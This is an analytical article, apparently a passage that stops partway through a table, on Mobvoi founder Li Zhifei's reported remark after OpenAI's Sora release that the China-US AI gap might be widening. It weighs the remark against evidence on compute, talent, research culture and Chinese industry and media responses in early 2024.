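# Li Zhifei on the China-US AI gap after Sora (February 2024)

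## Li Zhifei, Mobvoi and the release of Sora

In February 2024, the American company OpenAI showed Sora, a model that generates video from a written description. Days later, the Chinese entrepreneur Li Zhifei reportedly said that the gap between Chinese and American artificial intelligence might be growing. Li is the founder and chief executive of Mobvoi, a Beijing company that began with voice software and smartwatches. In 2023 it launched its own large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, like those behind ChatGPT.

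### Li's career and Mobvoi's position

According to Mobvoi's *Global Offering* (2024), the prospectus for its share sale, Li earned a bachelor's degree in thermal engineering and a master's in computing in Nanjing. He then earned two doctorates in computer science, one from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2005 and one from Johns Hopkins University in the United States in 2010. From May 2010 to August 2012 he worked on translation algorithms as a research scientist at Google.

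He founded Mobvoi that year. Apple had introduced its voice assistant Siri in 2011, and Li recalled in TechRadar's *Redefining the next generation of human machine interaction* that China had nothing like it. Mobvoi's first product was a voice-search app called Chumenwenwen, Chinese for "go out and ask". In China Money Network's *Google-Backed Mobvoi Dreams Of Powering Smart Hardware Revolution*, Li described the app's weakness, which was that people had to find it, download it and press a button before they could ask anything. So Mobvoi moved its software into devices, starting with the TicWatch smartwatch in 2015, followed by speakers and a rear-view mirror for cars. Google and Volkswagen's Chinese arm invested in the company.

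In 2020, Mobvoi built a text model called UCLAI and began selling AI-generated content, such as synthetic voice-overs. Caixin's *Chinese AI Firm Gunning for ChatGPT* (2024) recounts that in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Li announced that he wanted to build a Chinese version. Sequence Monkey, which handles speech and images as well as text, came out within months. Qu's *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave* profiled Li that year as one of many Chinese founders making the same move. Li was therefore himself following, which means reproducing a capability after someone else has shown that it can be done.

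Mobvoi was a small company. It reported revenue of RMB507.1 million for 2023 (about $72 million at the exchange rate in its prospectus), only 1.4% more than the year before. Generative products brought in less than a quarter of that revenue. One customer in the car industry accounted for 27.4% of it, under a project that ended in June 2023, and Mobvoi told investors to expect lower revenue from business customers in 2024. The company spent RMB154.7 million (about $22 million) on all its research and development, including work on watches and car assistants.

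Mobvoi's 2023 loss of RMB802.6 million was large relative to its revenue, mostly for reasons that had little to do with running the business. Early investors held shares that they could, in some circumstances, require the company to buy back. Under accounting rules, such shares count as debt, and the growth of that debt accounted for RMB753.8 million of the loss. If that increase, share-based pay and listing costs are excluded, Mobvoi made a profit of RMB17.5 million.

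The company was also trying to sell shares to the public. It had first applied for a Hong Kong listing in May 2023. Caixin's *Chinese ChatGPT Rival Mobvoi Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2023) put its value at the last funding round, three years earlier, at $756 million, and passed on a Bloomberg report that it hoped to raise $200 million to $300 million. When the offer came, in April 2024, Caixin gave the maximum as $44.3 million. Mobvoi published the papers from its successful listing hearing on 2 April, according to Liao (2024), in *AI Company Mobvoi Passes HKEX Listing Hearing*. The shares were due to start trading on 24 April, and Clifford Chance (2024), the law firm that advised the sponsoring banks, described Mobvoi as the exchange's first company in AI-generated content. (Its revenue has since shrunk, to RMB323.0 million in 2025, by Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2025*.)

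In February 2024, Li was waiting for approval to sell shares in a Chinese language-model company. He had no obvious commercial reason to say that Chinese AI was falling further behind, which is slight evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence about the gap itself, because Li knew first-hand what building a model on a small budget involved, but his position gave him no inside knowledge of OpenAI or of the much larger Chinese companies that were more likely to catch up with it.

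### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI presented Sora on 15 February 2024, already 16 February in China, where the Spring Festival holidays were ending. The length of the videos struck people first. Xinmin Weekly's *Sora 是不是横空出世* (roughly, "Did Sora come out of nowhere?") compared Sora's 60 seconds of continuous video with the three or four seconds usual in earlier systems. The exception was Google's VideoPoet, which had reached ten seconds only two months before. Longer videos are harder to generate because errors accumulate. A face or a street has to stay the same from one frame to the next, and it has many more chances to drift in a minute of video.

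The method combined ideas that researchers had already published. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes a network that first compresses a video, in both time and space, into a smaller numerical form. The system then cuts the compressed video into "patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. Patches do the job that tokens (words and pieces of words) do in a language model. A still image counts as a video with one frame, so OpenAI could train on images and videos of different shapes and lengths without trimming them to a standard size.

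Sora is a diffusion model. In training, it receives patches with random noise mixed in, together with text describing the video, and learns to predict the clean patches. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind OpenAI's GPT language models. William Peebles, a lead author on the Sora report, had published this combination, called a "diffusion transformer", with Saining Xie in 2023.

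OpenAI also trained a separate model to write detailed captions for all the training videos, and it used GPT to expand users' short prompts into long ones. Both steps made the videos match the prompts more closely.

A competitor could learn the outline of the method from this, but not how to repeat it. OpenAI left out the details of the model and its implementation. It did disclose one fact with a bearing on China: sample quality rose markedly as it spent more compute on training. (Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, used to train and run AI models.)

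OpenAI hoped such models would become what it called "world simulators". To continue a scene convincingly, a model has to get something right about how the scene works, and OpenAI pointed to signs of this that nobody had programmed in. Objects kept their shape as the camera moved. People and animals were often still there after being hidden or leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When prompted with the word "Minecraft", Sora rendered the game's world and controlled a player in it. OpenAI attributed all this to scale alone and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to general simulators of the physical world.

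The evidence for that was thin. OpenAI offered sample videos and a qualitative discussion, but no measure of how often Sora got the physics right. It was open about failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly. The technical report describes a man who eats a burger and leaves bite marks, but on the launch page OpenAI warned that a character might bite a cookie and leave no mark. The same page shows wolf pups appearing from nowhere and a plastic chair that does not behave as a solid object. OpenAI also acknowledged there that Sora could confuse left with right. Xinmin Weekly's writer noticed that the shop signs in the best-known clip, of a woman walking through Tokyo, only resembled Japanese.

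Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check how typical the good clips were. The company gave access only to "red teamers", experts who probe a system for possible harms, and to some artists, designers and film-makers. Everyone else was judging from examples that OpenAI had picked. Still, no other developer had shown a minute of coherent video. OpenAI later called the model "the GPT‑1 moment for video" in *Sora 2 is here*, an early proof that the approach worked. It has since withdrawn the Sora product.

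Chinese companies had their own video models at the time. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024) lists UniVG from the search company Baidu, MagicVideo-V2 from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and VideoCrafter2 from Tencent, all from the first weeks of 2024. Tencent's model made clips a few seconds long. Baidu's output often looked like stock footage stitched together to fit the text. ByteDance had advertised its model as better than the mainstream ones, but after Sora's release it admitted that its video work was at a very early stage and well behind the leaders.

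### What "the gap" can mean

Shan reports that one question trending on the social network Weibo on 21 February was whether Sora had "once again" widened the gap between Chinese and American AI.

The gap between China and the US can mean the difference in capability between their best systems on a given day, which in video plainly jumped on 15 February. It can also mean the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. The difference in capability can grow while the lag stays the same. If China always stays exactly twelve months behind while American progress speeds up, the difference grows because twelve months then contain more progress.

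A widening gap, as the term is used from here on, is a lag that grows over time. That is a stronger claim than saying that the lag is large. Write L₁ and L₂ for the dates on which the leader reaches two successive levels, and F₁ and F₂ for the dates on which the follower does. The lag is F₁ − L₁ at the first level and F₂ − L₂ at the second. It has widened if

F₂ − L₂ > F₁ − L₁, which is the same as F₂ − F₁ > L₂ − L₁.

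Put plainly, the gap widens when the follower takes longer than the leader took to get from one level to the next.

By this definition, Sora's release alone could not show that the gap was widening. The lag at Sora's level began on the day of the announcement and would last until a Chinese developer matched it, so its length was not yet known. A claim in February 2024 that the gap was growing required either a record of earlier lags or a reason to expect the next one to be longer.

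That same week, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360 Security Technology, wrote on Weibo that China's best language models "have neared the level of GPT-3.5" but were still a year and a half from GPT-4. OpenAI had released the first ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Feng's *Chinese entrepreneurs express awe and fear of OpenAI's Sora text-to-video generator* and Global Times' *Sora showcases potential of AI technology* (2024) both report Zhou's estimate. It is hard to check, because Zhou doesn't name a test behind the comparison in either report.

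"A year and a half" could mean that China would match GPT-4 a year and a half after OpenAI released it, or that China would need another year and a half from when he wrote. It cannot mean the time since GPT-4's release, because GPT-4 had been out for only eleven months when he wrote.

| How one counts | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| At the GPT-3.5 level: from ChatGPT's release to Zhou's post | about 14½ months |
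| At the GPT-4 level: from its release to Zhou's post, with no match yet | at least 11 months |
| At the GPT-4 level: Zhou's 18 months run from its release (match in September 2024) | 18 months |
| At the GPT-4 level: Zhou's 18 months run from his post (match in August 2025) | 29 months |

The last reading is probably closest to what he meant, since a week later, in Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024), he spoke of closing the gap in one to two years. Feng and Jiang were gloomier in *OpenAI's Sora pours 'cold water' on China's AI dreams*, putting the best Chinese companies "a number of years" behind in generative AI.

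OpenAI released GPT-4 only about 3½ months after GPT-3.5. If Chinese models drew level with GPT-3.5 in February 2024, they had to match GPT-4 by about the end of May to keep the lag from widening. Both readings of Zhou's figure give a later date, so his numbers imply a widening gap, though he did not say so.

The starting point is questionable, however. The Jiemian reporter Li Biao noted that Zhou had already declared in mid-2023, when 360 opened its language model to public testing, that GPT-3.5 had been matched "in many aspects". Zhou was speaking as a vendor at a product launch, but if he was right, the lag at the GPT-3.5 level had been only six or seven months. The lag at the GPT-4 level had exceeded that by the autumn of 2023, well before Sora.

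I would not rely much on either version. Release dates show when a company chose to publish, and two releases so close together make almost any follower look slow. Establishing a trend would require comparing more than two levels on the same tests.

No earlier lag in video was on record for comparison. By the rough yardstick of the 14½-month lag in language models, the lag in video would have widened if no Chinese developer had matched Sora by about the start of May 2025. The answer also depends on whether a match means a set of selected clips, which is all that OpenAI had shown the public, or a model that people could use.

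## What Li said and the reasons for expecting a wider gap

Li's remark that the gap might be growing comes from second-hand reports. His original wording was not available, so the venue and exact date are also uncertain. The word "might" makes the remark a suspicion, but a reporter or translator could have added it. None of the reasons below is known to be his.

Many people in China shared the suspicion. *Riding the AI wave* (Cheng, 2024) lists "is the gap widening?" among the questions people across the country were asking after Sora. Zhou Hongyi of 360 came close to Li's claim. Feng reports that he thought the gap "may be bigger" if OpenAI had other "secret weapons" in development. The common explanations that spring were a shortage of chips, the loss of top researchers, a preference for quick products over basic research, and the limits of following others' work.

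### Compute

The compute argument is that Chinese developers will reach each new level later because better models take more compute to train and US export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. OpenAI's finding that Sora improved markedly with more training compute supports the first premise. The export controls, which also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the GPUs that American companies were buying in bulk. Shan writes that Chinese buyers still obtained some through India, Taiwan and Singapore, but too few to train large systems.

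The GPU figures in circulation were rough. Shan cites Zhou's estimate that all of China had about 500,000 GPUs, at a time when Meta and Microsoft might each buy millions. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the Chinese model developer Baichuan AI, gave a far lower figure. According to Cheng, he said that China had only several thousand, while OpenAI was trying to connect ten million.

Wang's figure cannot be right as a national count. ByteDance alone had about 200,000 high-end chips, according to a rough calculation cited in *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. At a panel in Macau, summarised in *Chinese AI entrepreneurs in conversation* (Geopolitechs, 2024), Xu Bing, co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, said his company had about 45,000 and put the American advantage in computing power at roughly tenfold. Zhou's total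 is compatible with these numbers, though it is unclear which kinds of GPU he was counting.

OpenAI never disclosed how much compute it used for Sora. Shan supposes it used more than for ChatGPT, whose training took at least 10,000 A100s. Tang Jiayu, chief executive of the Beijing start-up Shengshu, cited an industry estimate that a developer would need about 10,000 A100-series chips to build a model like Sora fairly comfortably.

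If that estimate is right, one Sora needed 2% of Zhou's national total, or 5% of what ByteDance had, so a national shortage alone could not have kept China from building one such model. Part of the trouble was that many developers shared the chips. Cheng gives a count of 254 Chinese large models by October 2023, and 500,000 GPUs divided among them comes to fewer than 2,000 each. That is a crude average, since the big companies had far more and many of the chips were used for other work. A small company could not afford 10,000 chips. Shengshu had raised $14 million, or $1,400 per chip, and Mobvoi's entire research and development spending in 2023 comes to about $2,200 per chip. Both figures are a fraction of the price of an A100.

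At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, an audience member asked whether the state could have pooled the chips. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government, thought it might have been possible under the planned economy a few decades earlier, but would be very difficult now (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*).

The best evidence that compute held Chinese developers back comes from Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and Shengshu's chief scientist. His university team had built U-ViT, which, like Sora, puts a transformer inside a diffusion model. According to ChinAI, the team submitted its paper two months before the publication of the diffusion-transformer paper on which Sora builds. It then concentrated on images and clips of a few seconds, and Zhu named limited resources as one of the most important reasons. This is close to a natural experiment,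 because much the same idea emerged at about the same time but was developed with very different budgets. But as a start-up's chief scientist, Zhu had a motive to blame a lack of chips rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI also had advantages besides chips, including rich training data from its image generator DALL-E 3 and experience of running large training jobs.

However, a shortage of chips need not produce an equal shortage of results. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Fortune (2024) that his company had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the ban and obtained more H100s from its investor Alibaba. "We squeeze everything we can from the compute available," he said. He later called the sanctions a "double edged sword" in The Standard, because they had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Having few chips may also be less of a disadvantage in video, since video models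 have fewer parameters than the top language models and so need less compute, according to a later article in Digital Today. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, told the Beijing panel that the compute bottleneck was a relatively short-term problem, and Xu regarded compute as a commodity that China could acquire by investing enough.

This objection works well against the idea that China was stuck, but less well against the idea that it was slowed. Stockpiled chips go out of date, and American companies can also adopt efficient training methods once someone publishes them, which gives them both the methods and the chips.

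### Talent

For the argument about talent, Shan uses a count by the think tank MacroPolo. In 2022, 42% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China, yet 47% had earned their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States. Many of the researchers China educated were leaving.

According to Shan's other figures, 38% of the top-tier researchers working in the United States came originally from China. They make up 16% of the world total, or about a third of all top-tier researchers with Chinese first degrees (if "from China" means the same thing in both counts).

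The Sora team looked like an example. Shan counts about four people from China among its 13 members. Feng (2024), in *‘Shining on international stage’*, counts at least two, Jing Li and Ricky Wang Yu. Jing's old school in Wuhan publicly congratulated its former pupil. But Wang had been at OpenAI for only about two months, so counting members by origin is a poor way to judge who made the model possible. The share of people from China was lower on the ChatGPT team, at least nine out of 89.

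Shan also says, citing a white paper, that China was short of five million AI professionals. That shortage may matter for using AI across the economy, but it has little bearing on work at the frontier, since Sora's core team had only 13 people.

On the Beijing panel, talent worried the speakers more than chips did. Li Hang thought training talent mattered most in the long run, and he wanted Chinese undergraduate computing courses to be as demanding as those at top American universities. That is an odd place to look for the weakness, since by MacroPolo's count Chinese undergraduate education had produced nearly half of the top tier. China lost talent later, when graduates went abroad for further study and stayed. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, came closer to identifying the problem. He pointed out that the nine institutions publishing the most AI papers were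 all Chinese, with MIT tenth, and said that China now had to turn quantity into quality.

The most serious problem with the argument is that talent may depend on compute. Xu said in Macau that the best researchers were in the United States primarily because the most computing power was there, and that many would move if China closed that gap. If he is right, talent and compute are largely one reason, and counting them separately overstates the case. Researchers did sometimes move the other way. Within days of Sora's release, Chinese media reported that Jiang Lu, who had led video generation research at Google, had joined ByteDance. Zhu's team at Tsinghua also had the talent to find the central idea. But Xu's explanation leaves out the confusing visa and work-permit procedures that, according to Shan, made it hard for foreigners to take jobs in China, which more GPUs would not have changed.

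### Research culture

Shan thinks China's biggest challenge is that it lacks an environment for original breakthroughs. Chinese commentators describe such breakthroughs as going "from 0 to 1", which means creating a new method or kind of product rather than improving or applying an existing one. Shan argues that Chinese companies and institutes develop what the market wants and neglect long-term basic research. An unnamed industry observer says that "no one is doing the step from 0 to 1".

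Others gave similar accounts. Zhou Yu, who chairs a Beijing language-software start-up, told Cheng that American companies focused more on underlying technology and Chinese companies more on applications. *Media Revolution Triggered by Sora* (He and Dong, 2024) argued that the model had exposed China's weakness in technical innovation. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, conceded in Macau that the United States had more flexible finance and a social climate that better supported original work. He also blamed large Chinese companies for crowding out small ones.

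A country can lead in AI papers and patent applications and still originate few of the methods that everyone else adopts. According to the Stanford AI Index figures that Shan quotes, China produced 39.78% of the world's AI journal papers in 2021 and 51.69% of AI patent applications, but the transformer, on which both ChatGPT and Sora depend, came from the United States.

Sora is an awkward example for this argument, because little of it was new in principle. Li Hang told the Beijing panel that it showed some technical innovation but was not revolutionary, and that the main change was the switch to a transformer. He had an interest in saying so, since Sora had just overtaken ByteDance's own video system, PixelDance. But a Chinese university team had independently made the same switch in U-ViT, which supports his view and makes the blanket claim that nobody in China did original work false.

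OpenAI committed a large amount of compute to an approach before anyone had shown that it would produce a minute of coherent video. Liu described something similar with language models. He said his company had used the GPT method early and had beaten human performance in English reading comprehension with it, but OpenAI was the one that scaled it up. Zhou Hongyi told Global Times that the main gap was in "determining the technical direction". The argument that Chinese companies had the ideas but were slower to bet on them is better than the one about basic research. Compute matters here too, because a company with more of it can more easily risk some on an unproven approach.

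### Following

Followers have an advantage because the leader pays for the experiments that fail, and its announcement shows them which approach worked. Zhou Chengxiong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Cheng that latecomers face fewer risks and uncertainties for this reason. Shan makes a related point about the Chinese state, whose system for mobilising money and people may catch up quickly once it has a clear goal, such as a model like Sora. It is much less certain that this system can produce the next unexpected advance.

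Some companies expected to catch up very quickly. Du and Guan (2024), in *Sora Takes Another Step Forward*, quote the start-up Aishi Technology as promising in March to overtake Sora's then-current level within three to six months.

The word "current" matters because a company that only follows cannot start until the leader has shown a result. Its lag can be short, but never shorter than the time it needs to reproduce that result, and the leader moves on in the meantime.

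Catching up also depends on what leaders publish. Zhou Hongyi was confident that China could catch up in one or two years partly because, he said, following was not difficult "especially when peers release open-source projects or publish papers publicly". OpenAI had done neither in full with Sora, so *Sora: A Review on Background, Technology, Limitations, and Opportunities of Large Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had to be based on public technical reports and reverse engineering.

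That review appeared on 27 February, twelve days after Sora. Outsiders could quickly put together a plausible design, so keeping the architecture secret gave OpenAI little protection. But a working model also requires things that can't be copied from a paper. Saining Xie, co-author of the diffusion-transformer paper, said in Xinmin Weekly that the architecture was only a small part of a system like Sora. He gave most of the credit to OpenAI's talent, the scale of its high-quality data, and its enormous compute.

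Shan saw data as a weak point for China. Censorship had reduced the amount of text on the Chinese internet, and one Chinese team said it had only about a tenth as much Chinese training text as English. This argument is less persuasive for video, because ByteDance had an enormous supply of short clips from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with 743 million monthly users, and from TikTok itself, with over a billion. It still needed to select the good clips and describe them accurately, as OpenAI had done with its captioning model.

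OpenAI revealed with Sora that a minute of coherent video was possible, even though it withheld details of how it was done. For a developer deciding how to use scarce chips, knowing that it was possible may have been more useful than the missing details.

### From one release to a trend

Sora's release alone could not show that the lag was growing. Liu Qingfeng, talking about language models, said in May that iFlytek was about half a year behind GPT-4 and would catch up by June or July. He said the gap might widen to over a year once OpenAI released GPT-5, and then Chinese companies would close it again. His figures were a vendor's and much more optimistic than Zhou Hongyi's, but it is plausible that the gap jumps when the leader releases something and shrinks between releases. If so, anyone who compares the day after a release with the day before will find that the gap has widened, even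 if each jump is smaller than the last. The Weibo question about Sora was whether the gap had widened "once again", which makes sense only if it had narrowed in between.

A fair comparison would be between the gaps after two different jumps. Zhu, whose company was trying to build a Chinese Sora, made such a comparison when he said that the gap was not as wide after Sora as it had been after ChatGPT. This was an impression, and it compared video with text, but it weighed against Li's suspicion.

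If OpenAI had the unreleased "secret weapons" Zhou Hongyi mentioned, and they were stronger than its released models, the true lag was longer than release dates suggest. But this would make the lag grow only if OpenAI was holding its models back for longer each time.

A simple model helps to sort the reasons. Suppose that a system's level depends only on the compute behind it. The leader starts with r times as much compute as the follower. Each year the leader's compute multiplies by g and the follower's by h. The follower then matches the level that the leader had in year t after a lag of

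lag(t) = ln r / ln h + t × (ln g / ln h − 1).

If r is Xu's tenfold advantage and both sides' compute grows fourfold a year (a rate chosen for illustration), the second term is zero and the lag stays at about 20 months. If Chinese compute only triples each year while American compute still quadruples, the lag starts at about 25 months and grows by about three months a year.

So a large but steady American advantage in chips keeps the lag constant, and only a growing advantage widens it. If Chinese developers learn to get the same result from half the compute, r falls from ten to five, and in the first case the lag drops from 20 months to about 14. But that is a one-time reduction, and the lag can still grow afterward if American compute keeps growing faster than Chinese compute.

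Of the reasons people gave in 2024, compute was the most likely to widen the gap. Export controls limited the chips Chinese companies could add, while American companies could keep ordering the newest ones. If researchers follow compute, as Xu believed, each year's chip advantage would also draw more of them to the United States and widen the gap further. If the two countries' shares of researchers stayed at 2022 levels, talent would only help maintain the gap.

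Research culture seems more likely to cause a fixed delay than a widening gap. A company that waits for someone else to prove a direction loses roughly the same amount of time on each advance, unless the advances become harder to copy. Following the leaders also causes a fixed delay, as long as they disclose about as much as before. They did seem to be disclosing less, to China's disadvantage, from the openly published transformer in 2017 to the partly described Sora in 2024, but two cases are weak evidence of a steady trend.

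The case for Li's suspicion therefore depends mostly on whether the American advantage in compute was growing. The figures quoted after Sora are not enough to establish that, because Zhou, Wang and Xu each described a single moment and counted different things. The argument continued after the alarm over Sora had passed. The Decoder reports that at a later summit in Beijing, Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening, and executives there cited an American advantage in computing infrastructure of ten to a hundred times.

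## How Chinese media and industry answered

Nobody seems to have answered Li Zhifei by name. The public debate in February and March 2024 was about a worry he shared with many people. Several participants had an interest in selling their products or defending their government.

### February: cold water and a rally

On 17 February, Global Times, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, reported that many people on Chinese social media saw Sora as a sign of a growing gap with the United States. Zhou Hongyi of 360 said Sora was like a "barrel of cold water poured down China's head", a remark that Feng and Jiang quote from the business outlet Yicai. He added that OpenAI's suspected "secret weapons" could include GPT-5 or a system that taught itself to generate content. Zhou could safely guess that OpenAI had unreleased work, as any leading laboratory does, but his guess did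 not show how far ahead that work was.

Yin Ye, chief executive of the genomics company BGI, thought Sora would be harder to match than ChatGPT. In a video that Feng describes, he said Chinese rivals had felt confident after ChatGPT "because the focus was on language and text only", but that Sora had brought the laws of physics into the digital world. His argument relies on OpenAI's claims about world simulators, for which there was little evidence.

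Others were calmer. 广州市科普工作联席会议办公室's *科技速览* (2024), a press digest from a popular-science office in Guangzhou, quotes Fang Han, chief executive of the internet company Kunlun Tech, as saying that Sora was only about half a year ahead of its Chinese peers. In the same digest, Zhou says that computing power might be an obstacle to catching up, and that one answer might be for all Chinese AI companies to pool theirs. This would have required competitors to share their scarcest resource, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua doubted that the state could still arrange this.

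On Monday 19 February, the first trading day after the holiday, an index of 49 related Chinese companies rose by 11.9%, according to Feng. (China Briefing's *Navigating the Impact of OpenAI’s Sora on China’s AI Industry* gives 11.4% and the date as 20 February.) The index covered technology, entertainment and media companies, many of which could profit from video models whoever built them. One Beijing company, Sinodata, hoped to be among the first to buy access to Sora through Microsoft's cloud. The rise therefore does not show that investors expected China to catch up. It also reflected more than a week of news, because trading had stopped for the holiday.

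At a meeting on the same Monday, the commission that supervises companies owned by the central government told them to take up AI. *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the commission wanted them to build computing centres and assemble high-quality datasets combining different media. It also chose ten of them as champions but did not publish their names. Feng and Jiang call this a "knee-jerk response to Sora", which is doubtful because the meeting took place three days after Sora's release and the commission had probably been preparing for longer. China Unicom, one of the companies it supervises, had already set up an AI innovation centre in January.

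By 28 February, China Telecom had told Global Times that it was doing its part (*SOEs ramp up AI deployment as government calls for industry upgrades*, 2024). A day later, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences warned in 证券日报 (2024), a securities newspaper, that Chinese companies had not studied the underlying principles of AI enough. He said state firms should lay foundations first, or they would be building towers on sand.

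The stock market and the state had already begun to react by 21 February, when the question of whether Sora had "once again" widened the gap appeared on Weibo. Shan describes a heated argument among many users and influencers. According to Shan, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, and other senior managers told staff that this was a war the company could not lose.

### March: the parliamentary sessions and the premier's tour

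China's legislature and its main political advisory body both meet each March, and two of the most quoted commentators on Sora were members. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of iFlytek, sat in the legislature (China Daily, *Experts confident nation can close Sino-U.S. AI gap*, 2024), and Zhou Hongyi sat in the advisory body. Both ran companies that sold language models.

Some of the proposals Shan lists came from the chairmen of iFlytek and the phone maker Xiaomi, who wanted AI lessons in primary and secondary schools. Other members called for open platforms for sharing computing power and data. Sharing might have eased the chip shortage within a year or two, but the school lessons would take at least a decade to produce researchers. In its work report of 5 March, the government set out an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy. It was mainly a plan for using AI and did not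 require China to have the best models.

The bluntest assessment came on 13 March, just after the sessions closed, when Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation. State television showed some of the slides from a presentation to him. The South China Morning Post reports that they described Chinese AI efforts as "littered with many essential challenges in theory and technologies". Most Chinese developers had built their language models on Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, and the slides called this "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". Training a model with 100 billion parameters on China's own chips was "very unstable" because the chips came in dozens of kinds with different ecosystems.

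*China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) attributes the warning to the academy's researchers. But the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a start-up that works with the academy, and Zhipu confirmed that it was present. It told the newspaper that it had already built a model of that size. With its own model, Zhipu stood to gain if the government came to see dependence on Llama as a problem.

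The presentation was about language models, not Sora, and depending on Llama is different from falling further behind. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Building on it kept the Chinese lag short while Meta continued to publish its models, but the lag could have grown suddenly if Meta had stopped.

The premier promised AI developers more policy support and a "more relaxed environment". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, saw the emphasis shift "from absolute control toward development", and attributed this to the weak economy and a fear of falling behind. The premier also urged the semiconductor company Naura to speed up work on advanced chipmaking equipment during the same tour, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). This work addressed the cause of the compute shortage, but it would take years.

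### The arguments against alarm

Liu Qingfeng thought the contest was still over language models, where Chinese companies could do well, and that people were wrong to worry about Sora instead. In Cheng's article, he calls Sora "just a successful implementation of basic capabilities of GPT-4" in video. This is partly right, since Sora borrows from GPT, but a company with a good language model would still have had to build a separate video model.

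Liu's argument also shifts the comparison to language models, where China's record looked no better. By Zhou Hongyi's figures, Chinese developers were taking longer to reach GPT-4 than they had to reach GPT-3.5. Liu called it "impossible" for China to be left with a huge gap, but that does not rule out a smaller gap that keeps widening.

Liu also had a product to defend. In January, iFlytek said that its SparkDesk model beat GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest, in language understanding and mathematics, and would match it in every respect by the middle of the year. In May, Liu still put the company half a year behind GPT-4. He also claimed that work with Huawei had raised SparkDesk's training efficiency from 20–30% to 90%. If that means three to four and a half times as much useful work from the same chips, it would offset a good part of a tenfold American advantage in compute. A gain of that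 size could not be repeated, because 90% leaves little room for improvement.

Zhu Jun of Shengshu was optimistic for a different reason. He told ChinAI's source, a Chinese technology site, that China had a fairly good foundation in image and video work and was behind "a little in engineering technology". That foundation would matter less if Liu was right that language models would decide the contest.

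Zhou Chengxiong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was not selling a model, pointed to the lower risks that latecomers face. Chinese companies had the same advantage after ChatGPT, but Zhou Hongyi estimated that more than a year later they had only come close to GPT-3.5. Tang Lan, of the state-backed China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited a contrary saying in the field, "the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker." If this is true, starting late becomes a bigger handicap over time, which is a more general version of what Li suspected.

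Tang's remark appeared, oddly, in an article openly meant to keep up morale. Global Times' *The initiative for China's AI development is in the hands of China* (2024), published on 20 February, told readers not to be "overly worried". It conceded that China's generative models were "obviously falling behind" but pointed to the country's population, its industrial policy and its many opportunities to apply AI. Shen Yi of Fudan University added that the political system could ensure that AI was used in factories and not only to produce text and pictures. These advantages might help China benefit from AI, but they have little bearing on whether the lag was growing.

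Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory for human-machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and had often taken part in talks with American specialists, told Global Times that scholars on both sides expected the American lead in hardware and software to grow. In return, he said, the Americans admitted that China was ahead in applications and data collection. The claim about data collection is the weaker of the two. Zhang Feng, of the same Academy of Sciences institute as Zhou Chengxiong, told Cheng that high-quality data was hard to obtain in China because it was often unclear who owned it. Liu Wei also inferred from the talks that the two countries were equals in human-machine collaboration, since he reasoned that only equals want a dialogue. But governments also talk to weaker rivals, if only to learn what they are doing.

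Zhou Hongyi made the best case for building applications. He said GPT-4 "knows everything" but has no speciality, so a Chinese company could beat it in a particular business by training a model on data that nobody else had. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI did not offer its services directly in China. But an American company with its own data could do the same with a stronger model, and winning in one business would not shorten China's lag in frontier models.

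During the March sessions, the state-run newspaper China Daily went further, reporting that unnamed "industry insiders" believed Sora would narrow the gap by spurring Chinese companies to build similar products. But Sora would also spur American companies to do so. The newspaper reported that China already had all the core infrastructure for such a product. Its list of that infrastructure included DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model.

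In the same article Zhou said China was much further behind in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, than in AI. Sora was "fundamentally 'software'", he said, so China could close that gap in one to two years. But Sora runs on chips made with those machines, and a few weeks earlier Zhou had named computing power as a possible obstacle. He had also said in February that Sora might bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, within one or two years. If both forecasts were right, China would match Sora at about the time that someone, presumably OpenAI, built something far more powerful.

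### Promises with dates

Some companies committed themselves to a deadline. Du and Guan (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora Dazzles*, report that two start-ups announced new investment on 11 and 12 March and said they were aiming for Sora. Aishi's three to six months was the bolder deadline, while Shengshu promised to equal Sora's existing level within the year. Wang Peng of the Tencent Research Institute (not the Wang Peng who warned about towers on sand) thought the major Chinese developers could do it in about a year. Counted from Sora's release, the forecasts imply these lags:

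| Who | Implied lag behind Sora | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fang Han, Kunlun Tech | about 6 months | listed company working on video generation |
| Aishi | about 4 to 7 months | start-up raising money |
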